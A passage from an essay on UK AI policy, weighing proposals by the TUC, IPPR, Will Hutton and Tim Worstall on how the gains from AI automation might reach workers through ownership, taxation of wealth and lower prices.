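Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, reported that technology executives have asked for £20 billion, forty times the fund's original size. More money would make the stakes larger, but it wouldn't decide who benefits from them. Shearer and Davies (2025), in *Code Dependency*, argue that Labour's approach to AI could strengthen the technology monopolies and sideline the public benefit. They want forms of ownership that tie the technology to the public good.

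Two proposals would make the link to workers more direct. IPPR (2026) wants the government to return windfall gains from its Sovereign AI investments to the public. The TUC wants public investors, including the British Business Bank, to favour companies and technologies that create good jobs or improve existing ones. The bank also has a stake in Fractile, so it could start with its own investments. Without such a condition, British owners have the same reason as American owners to replace clerks. The TUC's proposal would probably help workers more than IPPR's, because it would affect which products companies develop, while IPPR's would share out the profits later.

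The best argument for Hutton's view is that if large pension funds owned British AI companies, millions of employees would own part of them through their pensions. He also supports higher contributions to workplace pensions, which would increase employees' share. But the largest pension pots belong to better-paid people, and higher contributions would leave some people with less to live on now.

### Taxing wealth or waiting for lower prices

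Hutton would also tax wealth more heavily. He calculates that Britain's wealth has more than doubled in forty years, to seven times national income, without a proportional rise in the tax it yields. He would raise more from inheritance tax, capital gains tax and council tax, which still uses 1991 property values, and cut pension tax relief for the better off. He sees no need for a separate wealth tax. Total taxation would rise at first to pay for investment and public services. He thinks it could begin to fall once the economy was growing faster.

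He did not design these taxes for AI, but they would apply to some of its gains. If AI moves income from wages to profits, shares become more valuable, and their owners pay capital gains tax when they sell. However, many shareholders in the big American AI companies live abroad and pay no such tax to Britain. A country can more easily tax owners who live in it, and this is a better argument for British ownership than the jobs it brings. But Hutton also wants founders to build their companies in Britain, and a higher tax on selling them gives founders a reason to leave. He offers them easier access to finance in return, which may not be enough for someone about to sell.

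IPPR would use the tax system earlier, to reward firms that raise their workers' productivity rather than those that automate their jobs. This would act more directly on how firms choose to use AI, but the tax office would have to distinguish between the two uses, and the same software can do both. In the firm that went from 100 people to 80, it made 80 people more productive and replaced 20.

Tim Worstall thinks the whole worry is misplaced. In the Adam Smith Institute's *But what if AI and the robots do take all our jobs?*, he argues that the owners of the machines cannot end up with everything. If machines make all that people want and people can consume it, everyone is rich. If people can't get it, they still have needs that the machines are not meeting, so they will have jobs meeting those needs for one another. His example is farming, where machines took nearly all the jobs and people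 who own neither land nor tractors now have more food at much lower prices.

Worstall's argument is a good answer to the fear that everyone will be left with no work and nothing to buy. Lower prices also help people whom bargaining power cannot help, such as pensioners and the unemployed. But the argument rules out only the extreme case. Everyone could have a job and still earn less than before, and the owners of the machines might outbid them for the land and energy they need.

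Prices also fall only if firms have to compete. If a handful of companies supply the AI, they can keep much of the saving, which is one reason IPPR asks for stronger enforcement of competition law. Worstall should want that too, since his argument depends on competition.

Housing can also stay expensive when other things get cheaper. Hutton notes that British house prices are at their highest for 140 years relative to incomes. Software may cut the cost of legal advice or accountancy, but it cannot produce more land in London, and a family that spends less on other things may bid more for a home.

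Farming also changed over generations, so many families left the land when children chose other work. Someone who loses an office job at 50 has much less time to wait for prices to fall. The Spectator reported that Lord Stockwood, the investment minister, has suggested a universal basic income to cushion job losses from AI. Hutton proposes a more conventional safety net of better income support and public services, paid for by taxing the wealthy a little more.
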